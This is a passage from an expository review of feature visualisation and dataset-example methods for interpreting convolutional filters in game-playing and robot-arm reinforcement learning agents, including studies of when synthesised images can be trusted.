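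Finally, they changed what the agent experienced during training. They retrained it on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites, the small pictures that represent objects. They also added noise to the agent's input images, either independent for each pixel or correlated between neighbouring pixels, and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs altered to mislead it. None of these changes noticeably improved the synthesised images.

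This is good evidence that the usual remedies are not enough for this agent, but weaker evidence that no version of the method could work, because the team did not pursue adversarial training far and judged image quality by eye. A limited search found no later attempt to repeat the work. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines five kinds of agent on CoinRun, each trained on ten levels, but it uses heat maps of influential image regions and reconstructions of frames, so it doesn't show whether newer agents would give clearer synthesised images.

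### Why a competent agent might produce such images

The team attributes this to CoinRun requiring little visual ability. An agent can recognise objects from small configurations of pixels that happen to identify them in this game. These shortcuts work reliably on game frames but unpredictably on the far larger set of possible images that activation maximisation searches.

A made-up detector shows how this could produce a cloud. Suppose a coin is the only strongly yellow object in a game, and a unit detects it by computing ReLU(R + G − B − 1.2) at each pixel, where R, G and B are the pixel's red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1.

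| Pixel | R, G, B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Brown wall | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 |
| Pure yellow, absent from the game | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 |

The unit detects coins perfectly on these frames, but its optimal input is pure yellow, which activates it twice as strongly as a coin does. If a later unit adds up these outputs over a patch, the optimal patch is yellow all over. The patch has no round outline because the unit never used one to detect coins. A penalty on extreme colours would make the yellow duller or the patch smaller, but it could not add the outline. The team saw something similar, although their channels surely compute something more complicated.

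One of the agent's errors also fits the explanation. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background lay next to a wall, and the network treated it as a coin. Its estimate of the chance of completing the level rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

The explanation can fit almost any result. Randomly generated sprites should make shortcuts based on particular sprites less useful, so clearer images after retraining would have supported the explanation. The images did not improve, and the team responded that simple shortcuts could still solve the modified game. That may be true, but they did not identify the shortcuts. A more direct test would be to take a game frame that activates a channel, erase everything except a few pixels of the object, and check whether the channel still responds.

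Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal had reached a similar view from Atari games in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019). They tried total variation, blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling, cropping and a more elaborate way of smoothing the gradients on a DQN agent. All gave images far from any valid game state, and they concluded that the agent's features were not complex enough for the method to produce meaningful images. However, they were maximising the network's outputs rather than its filters. Such and colleagues had also failed to interpret the images for DQN's outputs but could partly read some of their third-layer images, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

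### Robot arms in randomised scenes

If simple visual shortcuts cause the problem, agents that cannot rely on them should give better images. Tianhong Dai, Kai Arulkumaran and colleagues provide some relevant evidence in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. They trained agents to move a simulated robot arm to a red sphere using 64×64-pixel camera images. The sphere was somewhere on a table for the Fetch robot and anywhere in a cube 40 cm across for the Jaco robot.

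Some agents were trained with domain randomisation, in which the simulator changed the colours and textures of the robot, the floor and all other surfaces at every step, but left the target red. Some agents received joint readings, which give the arm's position and movement, in addition to the image, while others had to find the arm in the image.

The network has only two convolutional layers, so the second is its only later layer. Dai and colleagues synthesised inputs for whole channels in the best of five agents in each condition. They used 20 steps and applied random rescaling, random shifts and a slight blur at each one.

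The table shows how the second-layer images look and how often the agents reached the target, first in the ordinary scene and then with a distracting object added. In each pair of percentages, the first is for agents without joint readings and the second is for agents with them.

| Robot | Randomised training | Second-layer images | Ordinary scene | Yellow sphere added | Red cube added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
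| Fetch | No | Many plain red | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 87.5 | 77.5 / 24.3 |
| Fetch | Yes | Oriented red and blue structure | 98.3 / 99.7 | 97.0 / 99.5 | 91.3 / 96.3 |
| Jaco | No | Colour gradients | 99.5 / 99.5 | 28.1 / 45.1 | 27.4 / 25.8 |
| Jaco | Yes | Colour gradients, with some patternless images | 65.0 / 99.1 | 64.0 / 98.7 | 63.6 / 97.0 |

For Fetch, the images are consistent with the agents' behaviour. An agent whose filters respond to plain red should confuse the red sphere with a red cube, and the Fetch agent trained without randomisation but with joint readings usually failed when the cube was present. It performed much better with a yellow sphere. With randomised training, the second-layer images had more structure and the cube reduced performance only slightly.

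Jaco is an exception to this pattern because its second-layer images had structure even without randomisation. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the task demands more complex vision. But the structured images did not reveal a weakness in both Jaco agents trained without randomisation, which failed on about three quarters of the targets when the red cube was present and were also misled by yellow spheres. Since yellow light contains red, Dai and colleagues infer that these agents mainly looked for large areas with a strong red component.

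More structured images are not necessarily easier to interpret. The plain red images from Fetch have almost no structure, but their meaning is fairly clear because the target is the red object in the scene. A gradient from red to blue has more structure but is harder to interpret, because it could come from the target's edge, a contrast between the target and its background, or a colour difference unrelated to the target. A filter can also be important even if its image is almost empty. One first-layer filter in a Jaco agent gave an almost black image, but disabling it reduced the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%.

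The weights are another reason to be cautious about what randomisation changed. Dai and colleagues split each filter into waves of different spatial frequencies and calculated the share p(u, v) of its power in each. The entropy −Σ p log p is high when the power is spread evenly, as in random noise, and low when a few regular patterns dominate. They compared the distributions of entropy in agents trained with and without randomisation using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The statistic was 0.251 in the first layer but only 0.044 in the second.

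The second-layer difference was slight, though statistically significant, as small differences can be when there are many filters. The size of the second-layer weights changed more, with a statistic of 0.285. The extra structure in the second-layer images may therefore come largely from the first layer. The gradient for a second-layer channel passes through the first-layer filters to reach the image, so if those filters become better edge detectors, edges can appear in the second-layer image even when the second-layer weights are hardly more regular.

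Randomisation cannot be the only reason these images had recognisable colours and structure while CoinRun gave clouds, because Jaco's images were structured without it and CoinRun's did not improve with generated sprites. What was varied may also matter. The robot's surroundings changed at every step while the target kept its colour, so the agent had a strong reason to separate the target from many different backgrounds, whereas in CoinRun the team varied the objects themselves.

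The procedures differed too. Dai and colleagues maximised the average of a whole channel in the second layer and blurred the image at each step, whereas the CoinRun team maximised one activation in the third layer. The deeper target allows more odd combinations of earlier features. Nobody has run both procedures on both sets of agents, which would be the simplest way to separate the effect of the procedure from that of the agents.

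The difference may be partly due to how easy the images are to interpret. If the Fetch agent's scene contained ten kinds of red object, a plain red image from that agent might also count as a featureless patch of colour. CoinRun has coins, saws, boxes and several kinds of enemy, so colour alone seldom identifies an object.

### Using a learned generator to keep images realistic

Penalties and random shifts are only crude ways to keep synthesised images realistic. A stronger constraint is a generator, a second neural network trained to produce realistic images from a short list of numbers called a code. The search changes the code instead of the pixels, so it can find only images that the generator can produce.

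Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, developed this method for image classifiers. They used a generator G that had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a classifier. Its training rewarded it for matching the pixels of the original photograph, for matching the photograph's features in a classifier, and for fooling another network that tried to tell its pictures from real ones. To visualise a unit h, they kept both networks fixed and searched for the code

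ŷ = argmax [ Φₕ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ],

where Φₕ is the unit's activation. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit to the image and then through the generator to the code. They also kept each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations, based on the codes of real photographs.

The images were much more realistic than earlier ones. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues produced them for output units and for hidden units at every layer, so the method can be applied to single convolutional filters. Image quality fell when the networks they examined had a different architecture from the classifier used to train the generator.

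Realism creates a new problem, because a detail in the picture may come from either the unit or the generator. They argue that grass in the synthesised image for a lawn-mower unit is evidence that the unit also responds to grass. That argument is stronger when the search can change each pixel freely, because a generator trained on photographs may have learned that lawn mowers usually stand on grass, and could add the grass even if the unit ignores it.

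They tested for this confusion by training three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered classes contained photographs cut into quarters and rearranged for the first classifier, photographs with the colour channels swapped for the second, and blurred photographs for the third. Although the generator had learned only from normal photographs, the images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and blur, while many of those for ordinary classes looked normal.

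This shows that the generator did not simply make every unit's image look like a normal photograph. But the test used output units, whose correct answers the researchers had chosen in advance, and it altered the whole image. It would not show whether the generator adds a plausible accompanying object, such as the grass. One could test this by painting out the grass in the synthesised image and measuring the activation again. If the activation stays the same, the grass probably came from the generator.

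### Synthesised game states

Rupprecht and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning. For each agent, they recorded 10,000 frames of play and trained a generator on them. An encoder compressed each frame s into a code of 100 numbers, and a decoder turned the code into a reconstructed frame ŝ.

The ball in *Pong* covers so few pixels that an ordinary generator can leave it out with almost no increase in error. The training loss therefore gave more weight to errors at pixels where a small change would strongly affect the agent's output. It also penalised ‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖², where A(s) and A(ŝ) are the agent's outputs for the original image and its reconstruction, so that the agent would react to both in the same way. A further term kept the codes close to a normal distribution, which made it easy to draw new ones.

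With the generator g fixed, the search then minimised

E(c) = T( A(g(c)) ) + αR(c),

where c describes the distribution from which the code comes, R penalises departures from the normal distribution used in training, and T is a target that the user chooses. To find states where the agent strongly favours moving left, T is minus the estimated value of that action. To find states where even the best action looks bad, T is a smooth version of the highest value,

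T = Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ),

where qᵢ is the estimated value of action i and a larger β brings T closer to the true maximum.

All the targets in the study are functions of the agent's outputs, not activations of single filters. The results therefore concern the situations the agent rates as good or bad, not what a third-layer channel detects. One could target a channel's activation instead, but the generator might then need retraining. Its training penalty preserves the agent's outputs, so it could omit a detail that activates the channel without affecting any output.

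To measure how much the generator lost, Rupprecht and colleagues let agents play from reconstructed frames.

| Game | Original frames | Ordinary generator | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 14 | −8 | 14 |
| *Atlantis* | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| *Q\*bert* | 64 | 26 | 31 |

The full method preserved everything the agent needed in *Pong* and *Atlantis*, but in *Q\*bert* the score fell by about half. The reconstructions omitted or distorted some of what mattered to the *Q\*bert* agent, so the synthesised states could hardly show it correctly either.

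The synthesised states also gave clues about the agent's behaviour. In *Seaquest*, the researchers looked for states in which the agent valued each action highly, and many of the results showed very little oxygen, regardless of the action. Moving up is the only sensible action when oxygen is that low, so they inferred that the agent did not understand the need to surface. When they watched it play, it did die most often from suffocation.

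The inference was correct about the outcome, but the images are weaker evidence than they seem. The generator learned from frames of the agent's play, and an agent that often suffocates produces many frames with little oxygen, so the generator might draw low oxygen meters whatever the target. Comparing the synthesised states with random samples from the same generator, produced without a target, would show how much the target added.

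A similar problem arises when drawing conclusions from what the images do not show. In a driving simulator, the researchers trained an agent among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully, then synthesised states in which it expected a low return. None showed a car about to hit a person. They concluded that the agent had not learned how serious this was, and when they placed it among careless pedestrians, it ran people over. However, near-collisions were presumably rare in the frames used to train the generator, so it may have been unable to draw them. The test with careless pedestrians is much better evidence for the conclusion than the lack of such images.

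In the driving experiments, 73% of the synthesised states differed noticeably from the nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, so the generator wasn't just copying its training frames. But a new arrangement of familiar objects can still reflect what the generator has learned about the game more than what the agent has learned.

Later projects used generators to examine individual units inside an agent. In the undated slides *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues argue that agents with memory need realistic sequences of frames, because their behaviour depends on what happened earlier. They trained a generator to produce such sequences and showed ones that maximised or minimised the activation of a hidden unit.

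*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes a similar method for a CoinRun agent with memory. Most individual units in the agent's memory remained hard to interpret, even though the images came from a learned simulation of the game and resembled it. Combinations of units looked more meaningful, but the draft has placeholders where it should say what they represent. The result does not carry over directly to convolutional filters, but it does suggest that unrealistic images are not the only obstacle to interpretation.

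### Showing a range of images instead of the most extreme one

Even with a generator, activation maximisation looks for the image that excites a unit most, which may be unusual. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose describing a feature by how it changes the whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) the feature's activation. They look for a new distribution q whose average activation reaches a chosen level while q stays as close as possible to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is

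q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β sets how strongly the feature counts.

Suppose that 90% of a game's frames contain no submarine and give an activation of 0, 9% contain a submarine and give 2, and 1% contain an odd flash and give 4. Activation maximisation restricted to these frames would return only the flash. With β = 1, the new distribution contains about 43% empty frames, 32% submarines and 26% flashes, so a viewer would see that both the submarine and the flash excite the feature. With β = 2, the share of flashes rises to 84%, and as β grows, the result approaches that of activation maximisation.

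In the same framework, an image that maximises s(x) − λR(x), where R is a regulariser, is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) plays the role of p(x), so choosing R means assuming that some images are more likely than others. Penalising total variation, for example, means assuming that flat images are likely.

Zhou and colleagues draw images from q with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step they estimate the finished image and nudge the process in the direction that would raise the feature's activation. They tested this on an artificial two-dimensional distribution and on DINOv3, a vision model for natural images, neither of which is a reinforcement learning agent. Their features in DINOv3 were the units of an additional network rather than single channels. This network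 was trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

For 100 such features, four people and two language models rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for a recent form of activation maximisation and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model through text prompts. Average activations were similar for all three, so the new method did not produce clearer images by activating the features much less. However, the raters did not judge whether the concept was correct, and a realistic image may seem clearer even if it does not represent the feature faithfully.

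To use this approach on a game-playing agent, researchers would need a diffusion model trained on game frames instead of natural images. It would probably remove the clouds from the CoinRun images, but it might also hide what a filter responds to. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image model can favour realistic pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. If a CoinRun channel responds only to a few yellow pixels, a generator trained on the game would draw the complete coin on which those pixels normally occur. A viewer could then easily conclude that the channel recognises the coin's shape.

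## Proofs and tests of whether synthesised images can be trusted

Unlike a blurred image, a clear one can be misleading without looking wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in networks that classify photographs. They called a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's image without changing how the unit behaves on relevant inputs. They altered networks in two ways to show that activation maximisation is unreliable by this definition.

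### Networks altered to give false images

The first alteration works because activation maximisation usually starts from noise, and the image does not look like a photograph at any stage of the search. A small network can therefore learn to distinguish these images from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained such a detector on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from various stages of the search, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly.

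They attached the detector to InceptionV1. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and D the activation of one that responds to doughnuts. The detector's output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the search. A new unit computes

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F + kE − k),

where k is a constant at least as large as D and F ever become. With k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8, a photograph gives 0 + 8 = 8, the feather response, while an image from the search gives 3 + 0 = 3, the doughnut response. The gradient passes through the same switch, so the search produces a doughnut for a unit that ignores doughnuts in photographs.

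Repeating this circuit across the last layer gave every unit the image of some other unit. Replacing D with a filter whose weights formed a picture produced an image of the Mona Lisa. With every image in the last layer false, the network's first choice was still correct for 68.744% of photographs, compared with 69.146% before. The detector's occasional mistakes caused the small loss.

The second alteration needs no detector, because synthesised images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. In one layer of ResNet-50, another photograph classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added a filter with a strongly negative bias to each unit. Photographs never bring this filter's sum above zero, so its ReLU outputs zero. Once the search pushes the activation beyond the range that photographs produce, the added filter switches on and steers the image towards a chosen picture. The search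 then produced nearly identical images for all 512 units in the layer, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Few researchers have reason to deceive themselves in this way. But the alterations rely on synthesised inputs being easy to distinguish from real ones and producing activations outside the normal range, and both conditions can also occur in an unaltered network.

### A layer-by-layer test on an unaltered network

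Geirhos and colleagues next tested whether an ordinary InceptionV1 processes synthesised images in the same way as photographs. They chose units in the last layer, where each unit represents a known class. If the synthesised image for the cat unit shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

They picked ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. For each layer, they treated all the activations for one image as a long list. They compared pairs of lists using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank their entries in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. This gave three averages per layer: s_same for two photographs of the same class, s_diff for photographs of different classes, and s_syn for a synthesised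 image and photographs of its class. They rescaled the results so that each layer's score is

(s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A score of 1 means the synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more closely than photographs of something else do.

The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful image may differ from photographs in low-level features such as texture. Such differences less easily explain the low scores in the middle layers, because earlier work had described units there as responding to parts of objects. Some rise near the end is expected, since these layers feed the unit that the search was designed to excite.

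To check whether unfamiliar images always produce such low scores, the researchers recomputed s_same and s_diff with new photographs of the same classes, and then with photographs of objects outside all the training classes. Through most of the network, two unfamiliar photographs of the same kind of object were still more alike than a synthesised image and the photographs of its class. Unfamiliar subjects therefore don't explain the low scores, although synthesised images may differ from the training images much more than any photograph does.

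The score has some weaknesses. Its denominator is small in layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes, and a small denominator magnifies errors. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the difference was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over neighbouring layers. The lists also keep every position separate, so an image tiled with cat faces may match a photograph of a single cat poorly even if both activate the same channels. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing would show how much this matters.

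A high score would not prove that an image accurately shows what a unit detects, either. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic image of a cow in a field would pass the test but still misrepresent the unit.

### What the best image leaves undetermined

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that a better search cannot remove. They assume a perfect method, which finds the images that excite a unit most and least, along with the unit's activation for each. Pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1. The viewer may then use any rule to predict the unit's activation for other images.

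A viewer can ignore the images, always predict the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations, and never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is a unit with the same two images and the same two activations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. This remains true if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network. A second theorem shows that the viewer cannot even be sure whether an activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

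Two units that each look at two pixels illustrate the problem:

f(x1, x2) = 0.1 + 0.9·x1 − 0.1·x2

g(x1, x2) = 0.9 + 0.1·x1 − 0.9·x2

| Patch (x1, x2) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the most exciting for both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1), the least exciting for both | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| (1, 1), uniformly white | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0), uniformly black | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Activation maximisation gives the same picture for both units, but f mainly measures how bright the left pixel is, and g mainly measures how dark the right one is.

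These units are linear, like first-layer filters before the ReLU, so limiting the norm of the patches would give the units different best patches, proportional to (0.9, −0.1) for f and (0.1, −0.9) for g. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which depends on the unit being linear. If pixels are instead restricted to a fixed range, accurate prediction can be guaranteed only for units that are constant or linear functions of a single input.

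The theorem describes the worst case and does not show how often training produces misleading units. It also extends to real examples, because the five photographs that activate a unit most do not determine its response to a sixth.

If simplicity helps, people should find nearly linear units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units by measuring how much the gradient changed direction during the first steps of the search. People predicted activations better for units whose gradient changed direction less (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure of linearity showed no relation to how well people predicted activations, so this is only preliminary support.

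### What people can predict from the images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well synthesised images help people predict which photographs excite a channel. Participants saw two photographs and were asked which one strongly excited a given channel of InceptionV1, using either synthesised images or other photographs as a guide. In the first experiment, with ten participants, the guide had nine images that excited the channel strongly and nine that excited it very little. The second experiment, with 23 participants, also tried guides with a single image of each kind, and guides without the weakly exciting images.

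In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a task closer to a causal test. The 323 participants, recruited online, saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a channel, each with a square covering a different part, and judged which copy still excited the channel more.

| Task | With synthesised images | With photographs | With no guide |
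|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Same task, second experiment | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Same task, one example as a guide | 64% | 73% | Not tested |
| Choose between two covered copies | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50% in every row. Synthesised images therefore carry some information, but photographs were better in the first task and equally good in the second. People with experience of such networks did no better in the first task than people without it.

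The comparison may seem unfair to synthesised images, because the photographs used as a guide resemble the photographs people have to judge. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how a network responds to natural inputs. The covering task weakens the objection further. If activation maximisation isolated the cause of a response, as Olah and colleagues argue, people who saw its images should know which square hides that cause. But synthesised images helped no more than photographs, and simply choosing the copy with the main object still visible was right 63% of the time.

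These tests used photographs that excited the units very strongly or very weakly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, examined 767 units in nine models. Photographs were a better guide than synthesised images in every model they tested with both. For two models, they replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy with synthesised images then fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. People can often recognise an extreme example without understanding how the unit ordinarily behaves.

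### Methods from 2025 and 2026

One response to these findings is to match the activations of real photographs instead of searching for the highest activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For a hidden unit, it uses photograph patches that excite the unit strongly, and weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. This discourages repeated patterns and background that often appears with the relevant object. The paper reports that participants in a human study found its images easier to understand.

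The method makes the network process the image more like a natural one, but the image then depends on which photographs are chosen. The method also optimises something close to what the layer-by-layer test measures, so a high score on that test would be weaker evidence that the image can be trusted than the same score for an image made without such matching.

Using real images also has problems. Zhou and colleagues argue that selecting every image above an activation threshold includes many that barely exceed it, and that moving the threshold can change what a feature appears to mean. In their artificial two-dimensional example, a small increase in the target activation changed the selection 1.3 to 2.2 times as much with a threshold as with their alternative, which weights examples gradually.

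*Probing the Probes* (2025) synthesised images for directions in a network's activations that represent concepts such as boats and cats. The images were sometimes hard to interpret, but they exaggerated features of the intended concepts and were consistent with real examples. This was judged by eye for six concepts.

### Applying the results to game agents

The theorem covers neural networks in general, including the third-layer filters of an Atari agent. Considering only real game frames doesn't restore the guarantee, because two large enough networks can share the inputs that excite them most and least and still respond differently to any other frame. The standard Atari network is small and has a known layout, which rules out some possibilities, though the theorem doesn't establish how many. The theorem limits only what the synthesised image can establish by itself. A researcher who has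 the trained network can calculate a filter's response to any recorded frame directly.

The measurements on classifiers apply less directly to game-playing agents. Game frames have fixed layouts and few colours, so synthesised inputs are probably at least as easy to distinguish from them as from photographs. The colour clouds synthesised for CoinRun resemble nothing in the game. A researcher could check for activations outside the normal range by dividing a filter's response to its synthesised input by its highest response during recorded play. A ratio of ten would mean that the image shows how the filter behaves far outside the range recorded in those games.

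The human accuracy figures should not be applied to agents, because they depend on how varied the images are and how familiar people are with the objects. The prediction tasks could be repeated with game frames, but the frames used as a guide and those used for testing would have to come from separate games. Frames recorded within the same second are nearly identical, so people could match them without understanding the filter.

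The layer-by-layer test needs a larger change, because game frames have no class labels. For a third-layer channel, the patches that excite it most could take the place of a class. In the standard Atari network, the test could run as follows:

1. Record many games and take the 36×36-pixel patch, across all four frames, that most excites the channel in each game.
2. Collect patches for other channels in the same way.
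3. Synthesise an input that excites the chosen channel at one position, so that it also covers 36×36 pixels.
4. Pass every patch through the network. Each gives 8×8×32 = 2,048 first-layer activations and 3×3×64 = 576 second-layer activations.
5. Calculate the three average correlations and the score for each layer.

Suppose that in the second layer the average correlation is 0.5 between patches for the same channel, 0.3 between patches for different channels, and 0.32 between the synthesised input and the channel's own patches. The score is then (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. The synthesised input would excite the channel mostly through activations that are uncommon when real play excites it, so a description based on that image would be of little use for understanding the channel's role in the game.

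Patches of empty water or sky could make all the correlations high, so subtracting each activation's average over recorded play before computing them would help. The second layer also feeds the chosen channel directly, so any input that excites the channel must share some second-layer activity with the real patches. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much similarity arises for this reason alone. The Atari network has only two layers before the third, too few to show the kind of trend with depth found in InceptionV1.

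Geirhos and colleagues ran their test on InceptionV1. The studies that synthesised images for filters in Atari, robot-arm and CoinRun agents date from 2018 to 2020, before the test existed, so their images were published without this check.

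## Game frames that excite a later-layer filter

A recorded game frame always looks like the game, so it avoids the main weakness of synthesised images. Researchers can run the agent and collect the frames that excite a filter most strongly, which they call dataset examples. In CoinRun, researchers could use these examples to give filters readable labels where synthesised images showed only clouds of colour, but some of the labels were incomplete and others failed on particular frames.

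### Finding the frames

Such and colleagues released software that automates the search for Atari agents. It works in four steps:

1. Run the trained agent in its game and pass every observation through the network.
2. Store the chosen filter's map of activations for each observation.
3. Sort the maps by their single highest activation and record where in the map each peak lies.
4. For the maps at the top of the list, cut out the part of the frame that could have influenced the peak.

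The last step is to find the peak activation's receptive field, the patch of the frame it depends on. In the standard Atari network, the receptive fields of neighbouring third-layer activations start 4×2×1 = 8 pixels apart, so the activation at column p and row q depends on pixels 8p to 8p + 35 across and 8q to 8q + 35 down. For example, a peak at column 3 and row 5, counting from zero, depends on pixels 24–59 across and 40–75 down.

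Sorting frames by a filter's peak activation can give a different order than sorting by its average. A map with one activation of 5 and 48 zeros has a higher peak than a map with 49 activations of 1, but a lower average (about 0.1 versus 1). *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) uses the average for photographs. The peak is better suited to games, where the object of interest may cover a small part of the screen.

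The Atari collection stores 2,500 steps of play for each agent, and frames a few steps apart are nearly identical, so the top six frames could all come from one brief event. Each printed patch also shows only one frame, while the filter's input covers four, so if the filter responds to movement, the patch shows the moving object but not its motion.

### A neuron that followed the submarine

Such and colleagues noticed their clearest later-layer feature while watching videos that show the game beside the activations of every layer. In an Ape-X agent playing *Seaquest*, the brightest channel in the third layer (they call a channel a "neuron") followed the player's submarine around the screen. Uber's account mentions several third-layer neurons that seemed to do this and examines one of them.

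They checked this impression with the patch finder. In all six observations that most excited the neuron, its activation peaked at the submarine. They then synthesised an input for the same neuron, and the result was a screen tiled with blobs that resembled the submarine. When they passed this image back through the network, the neuron was highly active across its whole map.

The video is probably the most informative of the three, because it shows the neuron at every moment of play, not only when it is most active. If the neuron also responded to every passing fish, the video would have looked different. The six patches are weaker evidence than they seem, because each covers 18% of the frame and could contain the submarine by chance. When the submarine is near the middle of the frame, between 16 and 25 of the 49 possible patches contain its centre. If the patch positions were random and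 independent, all six would contain it between about 0.1% and 2% of the time. This is still fairly strong evidence, since the researchers had already picked the neuron from the video and weren't choosing the best result from 64 channels, although frames from one run of play are not independent.

The synthesised image shows that submarine-like shapes excite the neuron even without the rest of the scene. Passing the image back through the network adds little evidence, because the search produced the image by raising that same activation. These views are less independent than Uber's argument for combining evidence requires, because they all concern one neuron in one agent and two cover only its strongest responses. They still support the claim that this neuron's strong responses during play follow the submarine.

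Uber goes further and describes the neuron as evidence that the network had learned to recognise its own "virtual body". The neuron's input contains only pixels, not the agent's button presses, and the tiled image excited it at every position. The neuron therefore seems to respond to anything that looks like the submarine, whether or not the player controls it. Adding a second, uncontrolled submarine to a frame would test this directly.

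The stored data would also allow a stricter check of the basic claim. Each frame comes with the console's memory, 1,024 bits that fully determine the state of the game, including the submarine's position. A researcher could use this to measure how far the neuron's peak lies from the submarine in all 2,500 frames, and how often the neuron is active elsewhere. Such and colleagues don't report these measurements.

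No comparable neuron was found in the agents trained with the evolution strategy or the genetic algorithm, where activity seemed to be spread over many neurons. This may reflect a difference in how the networks represent the game, but the agents also behaved differently. In all three runs of each evolutionary method, the submarine dived to the bottom and stayed there, shooting fish until it ran out of oxygen. Ape-X moved around much more. A neuron that follows the submarine is easier to notice in a video when the submarine moves, so a fair comparison would pass the same recorded frames through all the networks.

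### Labelled directions in CoinRun

In 2020, the CoinRun team examined a whole layer instead of a single channel. They chose layer 2b, the third of five convolutional layers and the one whose features they found easiest to interpret. They combined its 32 channels into a smaller number of features before looking for examples.

They sampled a few thousand frames, spaced well apart in the agent's play, and passed them through the network. They then arranged the activations in a table A with one row for every position in every frame and one column for every channel. If padding keeps the maps at 32×32 positions, each frame contributes 1,024 rows, and 3,000 frames contribute about three million. Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, approximates this table as a product

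A ≈ W H, with no negative numbers in W or H.

Each row of H is a direction that assigns a weight to every channel. Each row of W gives the amount of each direction at one position. The activations are never negative after ReLU, so the method can be applied to them directly. Because the directions cannot cancel each other, each tends to describe a part of the scene.

A small example with three channels and two directions shows the idea. Let the directions be (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

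| What is at the position | Activations of the three channels | Amount of first direction | Amount of second direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Partly hidden coin | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Coin touching a buzzsaw | 4, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |

The first two channels always rise and fall together, so the factorisation merges them into one feature. In the real network, most directions put nearly all their weight on one channel. The CoinRun directions are therefore close to a selection of the most relevant channels, and findings about a direction roughly apply to a filter.

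To label a direction, the team found the positions where it was strongest, limited how many examples could come from the same place on the screen, and displayed the patch of the frame at each position. A person then wrote a label. The labels for 16 directions are listed below.

| Kind of label | Labels |
|---|---|
| One object or part of the scenery | Coin; buzzsaw obstacle; short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; step; left edge of box; top left corner of box |
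| The same label for two directions | Left end of platform (twice); right end of platform (twice) |
| A part of the screen | Top/right edge of screen |
| Two alternatives | Buzzsaw obstacle or platform; agent or enemy moving right; velocity info or left edge of screen; left end of platform or bottom/right of screen? |

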